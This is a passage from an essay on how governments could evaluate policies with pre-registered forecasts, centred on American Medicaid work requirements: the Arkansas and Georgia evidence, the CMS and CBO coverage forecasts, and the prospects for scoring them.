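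A Kalshi market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars is a closer parallel to government statistics, which are also often revised after they are first published. Under its rules, the market settled on the first figures that a major news source published. *The New York Times* printed a number within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi used the first, so people who had forecast the final audience correctly lost their bets.

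Employment figures change as late tax returns arrive. A contract on the job-training pilot would have to name the records, the date the evaluators extract them, and whether later corrections count. It would also need a rule for trainees who move abroad or become self-employed. The ministry should settle these details with the evaluators and ask for objections before trading opens, because contract holders will then have a financial stake in how the rules are interpreted.

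## Work requirements in American Medicaid

Medicaid work requirements make some adults work, or do something similar, to keep their public health insurance. American politicians have argued about the policy since 2018. They lack the shared goal of a job-training pilot, where everyone involved wants the trainees to find work and can usually agree on what to measure. The first states to try work requirements did so under a law that requires an evaluation, and Congress has since extended the policy to most of the country.

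Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes. The states run it and share the cost with the federal government, which oversees it through the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the regulation behind the new national work requirement, puts 2025 enrolment at about 82 million and the cost at nearly $1 trillion. About 20 million of those enrolled belong to the "adult group", people aged 19 to 64 whom states have been able to add since the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Forty states and the District of Columbia have added them.

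Section 1115 of the Social Security Act lets the federal health secretary approve demonstrations, in which states depart from Medicaid's usual rules to test new approaches. About a third of Medicaid spending goes through demonstrations, and every state that runs one must evaluate it.

### What a state has to file

CMS's *Developing the Evaluation Design* asks a state to begin with the demonstration's goals and turn them into measurable questions and quantifiable hypotheses. The design also has to cover the data, the baseline, the comparison group and the tests of statistical significance. CMS reviews it, and the state must publish it within 30 days of approval (CMS's *Preparing the Evaluation Report* sets the same rule for the results). States are expected to use an independent evaluator. The law firm Manatt lists the usual deadlines:

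| Document | Usual deadline |
|---|---|
| Draft evaluation design | 180 days after CMS approves the demonstration |
| Revised design | 60 days after CMS sends comments |
| Interim report | One year before the demonstration expires |
| Draft final report | 18 months after the demonstration ends |

On paper, this is stricter than Britain's registry because an outside body approves the plan and the public can read it. But a state can start its programme before submitting a draft plan if it does so within six months of the programme's approval. Newer CMS guidance, as summarised by the research organisation NORC, emphasises hiring the evaluator before the programme starts. A quantifiable hypothesis also need not include a success threshold. For example, "The requirement will raise employment" is testable but doesn't specify how large a rise would justify the policy.

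The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2018) that the federal government had not required complete and timely evaluations from states and was not publishing the results of its own. GAO found that Massachusetts could pay seven hospitals up to $690 million to improve care and cut costs, but after five years the evaluation reports drew no conclusion about either. Some states took up to seven years from the start of an experiment to finish a report, according to KFF Health News' *Evaluations Of Medicaid Experiments By States, CMS Are Weak, GAO Says*.

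The health department also extended demonstrations before it had seen a final report. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that opposes work requirements, notes that when the department did this, it moved the report's due date past the end of the extension. A state could therefore keep its programme without ever having to show that it worked.

CMS issued better guidance from 2017. In *Improving the Quality and Timeliness of Section 1115 Demonstration Evaluations* (2020), MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, said CMS had taken significant steps, but found that states still struggled with methods and that it was unclear whether anyone would use the evaluations to make policy.

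### Arkansas, 2018 to 2019

Arkansas began removing people from Medicaid under a work requirement before CMS had explained how to evaluate one. From June 2018, people aged 30 to 49 in Medicaid's adult group had to complete 80 hours of work, training or community service a month, or qualify for an exemption, and report this online every month. Anyone who fell short for three months in a year lost coverage. CMS published its guidance on evaluating such policies on 14 March 2019, nine months after the requirement took effect (AONL, 2019).

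Within weeks a federal judge stopped the programme. According to *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?*, a 2024 review, the judge ruled that it did not serve Medicaid's primary objective of providing medical care to people who cannot afford it. An appeals court agreed. Arkansas had by then removed from Medicaid about one in four of the people subject to the rule.

The useful evidence came from academics who had no part in the official evaluation. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues used the rule's age limits to build a comparison group. Arkansans under 30 or over 49 did not face the requirement, and neither did people of any age in other states. The method compares changes in three steps, shown here with invented numbers:

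1. In Arkansas, coverage falls by 8 points among people aged 30 to 49 and rises by 1 point among other adults. The 30-to-49 group has lost 9 points relative to its neighbours.
2. In other states, coverage rises by 2 points among people aged 30 to 49 and does not change among other adults, so that age group has gained 2 points.
3. The estimated effect of the requirement is the difference between the two, a fall of 11 points.

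The second step removes any change that affected people in their thirties and forties everywhere. *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance projections* (Hong and Hopkins, 2026) gives the actual estimate as a fall of more than 10 percentage points in the share with Medicaid or subsidised private insurance. Some of the people who lost coverage had trouble with the online system, had no internet access or wrongly believed the rule did not apply to them.

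Employment did not change significantly over about 18 months. Anuj Gangopadhyaya and Michael Karpman reached the same conclusion in 2025 with national survey data. *Health access and prevention under Arkansas' market-based Medicaid expansion* makes a cruder comparison between low-income Arkansans and people in Kentucky, Ohio and West Virginia. The Arkansans were 14.1 percentage points less likely to have insurance in 2011 and 5.1 points less likely in 2021, and the gap narrowed throughout except in 2018.

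The loss of coverage is well established. The finding on employment is a little weaker, because the requirement lasted only ten months and a survey can miss a small gain. Nobody had set a success threshold, so supporters could say the test was too short. But if the rule had moved large numbers of people into work, three studies should have detected some of the increase.

### Georgia's 25,000

Georgia made a testable forecast for its Medicaid work requirement. In July 2023 it opened the program to previously ineligible adults with incomes up to the poverty line, provided they worked or did an equivalent activity. The state expected 25,000 people to enrol in the first year, but 4,300 did, about 17% of the forecast. The state's Medicaid agency attributed some of the shortfall to paperwork and recommended simpler reporting.

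This forecast needed no comparison group, since without the programme nobody in that position could have enrolled. But it covered only enrolment, not whether the condition led anyone to take a job. People also judge the 4,300 differently, because it is a gain over Georgia's old rules but small compared with enrolment in the states that added the whole adult group.

During Donald Trump's first term, CMS approved work requirements in 13 states, but only Arkansas and Georgia launched them. Courts blocked some, and the Biden administration withdrew the approvals. New Hampshire stopped on its own when it was about to remove roughly one in three of the people affected, according to CBPP's *Analysis Justifying Trump Administration's Medicaid Work Requirement Rule Is Deeply Flawed*. The results from Arkansas and Georgia did not answer the question the demonstrations were set up to answer.

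### A national requirement

Congress nevertheless included a work requirement in the tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. States must apply it to the adult group by 1 January 2027. People must spend at least 80 hours a month on work, training or community service, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Exempt groups include pregnant women, parents of children aged 13 or under, and people whom a state classes as medically frail. States check compliance at every renewal, now twice a year, and may ask for as little as one month of activity since the previous renewal. Because the requirement is now part of ordinary Medicaid law, most states have no section 1115 duty to evaluate it, although states must report monitoring data to CMS.

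Two official bodies published forecasts before the start. CMS expects 2.3 million fewer people on Medicaid in the 2027 fiscal year and 3.1 to 3.3 million fewer in each later year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects a much larger effect. Both forecasts separate people who do not meet the rule from people who meet it, or are exempt, but fail to prove it:

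| People losing Medicaid in 2034 | CMS | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| Do not meet the rule | about 1.9 million | 2.9 million |
| Meet it or are exempt, but lose coverage over paperwork | about 1.4 million | 2.8 million |
| Total | 3.3 million | 5.7 million |

The split in the CMS column follows from its two assumed rates. CMS assumes that 74% of the adult group will have to comply and that 12% of those people will fail to, which is 8.9% of the group. It also assumes that 7% of everyone else in the group will lose coverage over paperwork, which is another 6.4% of the group. The total is about 15%.

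CBO relied on evidence from Arkansas and Georgia, while CMS wrote that it had "not relied on these previous demonstrations". CMS argues that people chose to join Georgia's programme, and that Arkansas reinstated people it had removed. The point about Georgia is fair, but Arkansas applied its rule to people who were already enrolled, as the new law does, which makes it the closest precedent available. Arkansas's experience may still overstate the losses to expect under the new law, because reporting every month is harder than proving one month's work at renewal. *CBO likely overestimates effects of Medicaid reforms*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also argues that CBO's estimate is probably too high. Hong and Hopkins, who work at CBO, accept that the evidence is thin and that applying two states' experience to the rest requires assumptions.

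CBO's record doesn't settle the matter, because its errors have gone in both directions. It greatly overestimated how people would respond to the Affordable Care Act's penalty for going without insurance. But the 2025 law also tightened the work requirement for food assistance (SNAP), and the number of people using SNAP fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than CBO and others had expected.

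CMS expects the federal government to save $350.3 billion over ten years, and CBO put the figure at $325.6 billion (American Hospital Association, 2025). The forecasts are further apart than these totals make them look. CBO expects more people to leave Medicaid but smaller savings, partly because its ten-year period began in 2025, before the rule applied, while CMS assumes the full effect from the start. Anyone scoring the forecasts later would first have to account for this difference.

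#### Five million new workers

In the regulation's four scenarios, between 4.4 and 5.4 million people move into work or another approved activity, and CMS puts the net benefit to society at about $52 billion a year. CMS adds that this is not an independent forecast. Elsewhere in the regulation, it says that nobody can quantify from the available data how many people will start working.

The estimate that at least 30% of able-bodied adults on Medicaid will change what they do comes from comparing two numbers. About 50% did no paid work in 2024, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and CMS assumes that roughly 80% will meet the rule once it applies. But the 80% is based on survey data about what enrollees already do, and it includes students and some people who are ill or caring for others. Much of the 30-point gap may therefore come from describing the same people's current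 activities in two ways. In *The Administration's Flawed and Misleading Claims About Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), Leighton Ku, a health policy professor, writes that he has never seen regulatory assessments "so untethered from the evidence". Ku is a committed critic, but the arithmetic supports his criticism of this figure.

A registered forecast would have needed a baseline and a comparison group, and writing them down would probably have revealed the problem.

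#### Where things stood in December 2026

In mid-November 2026, CMS offered states a six-month delay in enforcing Medicaid work requirements. A state that accepts can check who meets the requirements but will not remove anyone for failing them before 1 July 2027, according to *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026). States had until 11 December to decide. About a dozen had said they would use the extra time, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Nebraska had started its requirements in May, and Iowa, which declined the delay, was due to start on 1 December. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes.

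This uneven start gives evaluators two comparisons that Congress did not plan. They could compare states that enforce the rule in early 2027 with states that wait, but states chose their own timing, and those with the worst computer systems had the most reason to delay. A better comparison is between people with different renewal dates in the same state. If a state enforces the rule from January, someone due for renewal that month faces it five months before someone due in June. The renewal month depends largely on when each person first enrolled, which is close enough to random assignment to be useful. This comparison can show only short-term effects, since everyone will have been through a renewal by the summer.

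An evaluator who filed an analysis plan before January would meet the strictest of Burlig's conditions, because the events would not have happened yet.

### Supporters and opponents want different things

Even if an evaluator did all this and found that employment had not risen, many supporters would not change their minds, because employment was never their main goal. Some think fairness requires healthy adults to give something in return for help from taxpayers. In the House Budget Committee's *Congressional Budget Office Letter Sets Record Straight on OBBBA's Medicaid Provisions* (2025), the committee's Republican chairman, Jodey Arrington, said that the only people coming off Medicaid would be "ineligible, illegal, or able-bodied adults refusing to work". On that view, removing people is how the policy is supposed to work, so a 3-point rise in employment would not be a relevant threshold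 for success.

Opponents who believe that sick people should get treatment whether or not they have a job would similarly oppose the requirement even if it raised employment by 5 percentage points. The Arkansas judge faced a version of this dispute, because the state was testing whether the requirement met a goal other than the one the law set for Medicaid.

The stated aims are also vague. In *Community Engagement*, CMS hopes that people will "escape isolation and dependency, build confidence, and achieve self-sufficiency". No one has said how to measure any of these, or when they should be achieved. The vagueness comes partly from fear of blame and partly from divisions within the coalition that passed the requirement. Some legislators voted for it to save money and others to get people into work, and the two aims conflict. All of the $350 billion that CMS expects to save comes from people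 leaving Medicaid. If everyone responded by working 80 hours a month and filing the forms, the saving would be close to zero. Naming either aim as the primary outcome would have made it clear to legislators who wanted the other that the policy would fail by their standard.

### Elections and later governments

The final report on a five-year demonstration is due 18 months after it ends, or six and a half years after it starts. At least one presidential election falls in that time, and more often than not two. Eleven of the 13 state experiments never started, partly because a new administration withdrew approvals that the old one had granted. The national requirement had a similar timing problem. Its deadline fell two months after the November 2026 elections, so nearly all voters chose a new Congress before the rule had affected anyone in their state.

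Peterborough's investors had a contract, so the government had to pay them even after it abandoned the pilot's last phase. Voters have no such contract, and if Congress had written into the 2025 law that the work requirement would end unless employment rose by 2 points after three years, a later Congress could have repealed that provision. An expiry date is slightly stronger because legislators must act to keep the policy, but they can still renew it without reading the evaluation, as the health department did with its demonstrations.

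These are serious limits, and I don't think better plans would remove them. But a government can publish numerical predictions that its successors cannot erase, as CMS and CBO have done.

### What a registered forecast can still do

Filing a forecast in advance shows which parts of an argument are about facts. How many people will lose coverage is a factual question, on which the two official bodies' estimates differ by 2.4 million, and so is whether employment will rise. Whether healthy adults ought to work for their insurance is a question for voters that data can't answer.

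Even the argument from fairness depends on who loses coverage. It supports removing people who refuse to work, but not somebody who works 30 hours a week and did not understand a letter. Arrington's statement amounts to a prediction that almost nobody like that will lose coverage. CBO expects such people to make up about half of those who lose it, and the administration's own assumptions imply around two in five. As CMS points out, some of them will have ignored the letter because they have other insurance, so neither share measures injustice. But an evaluator could check payroll and school records for everyone a state removes and report how many had met the rule. That number would be a better primary outcome than employment because supporters and opponents both have a reason to want it.

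Readers committed to one side may still explain the result away, as the Danish politicians did with their satisfaction figures. The result is most likely to influence undecided readers and state officials who have to choose whether to check every six months or more often.

The forecasts also need an earlier date, because nobody can score a prediction for 2034 if Congress has repealed the requirement by then. CBO and CMS could each publish forecasts for December 2027 of the number of people removed and the share of them who had met the requirement. Trump can veto a repeal until January 2029, so the requirement will probably last long enough to check these forecasts.
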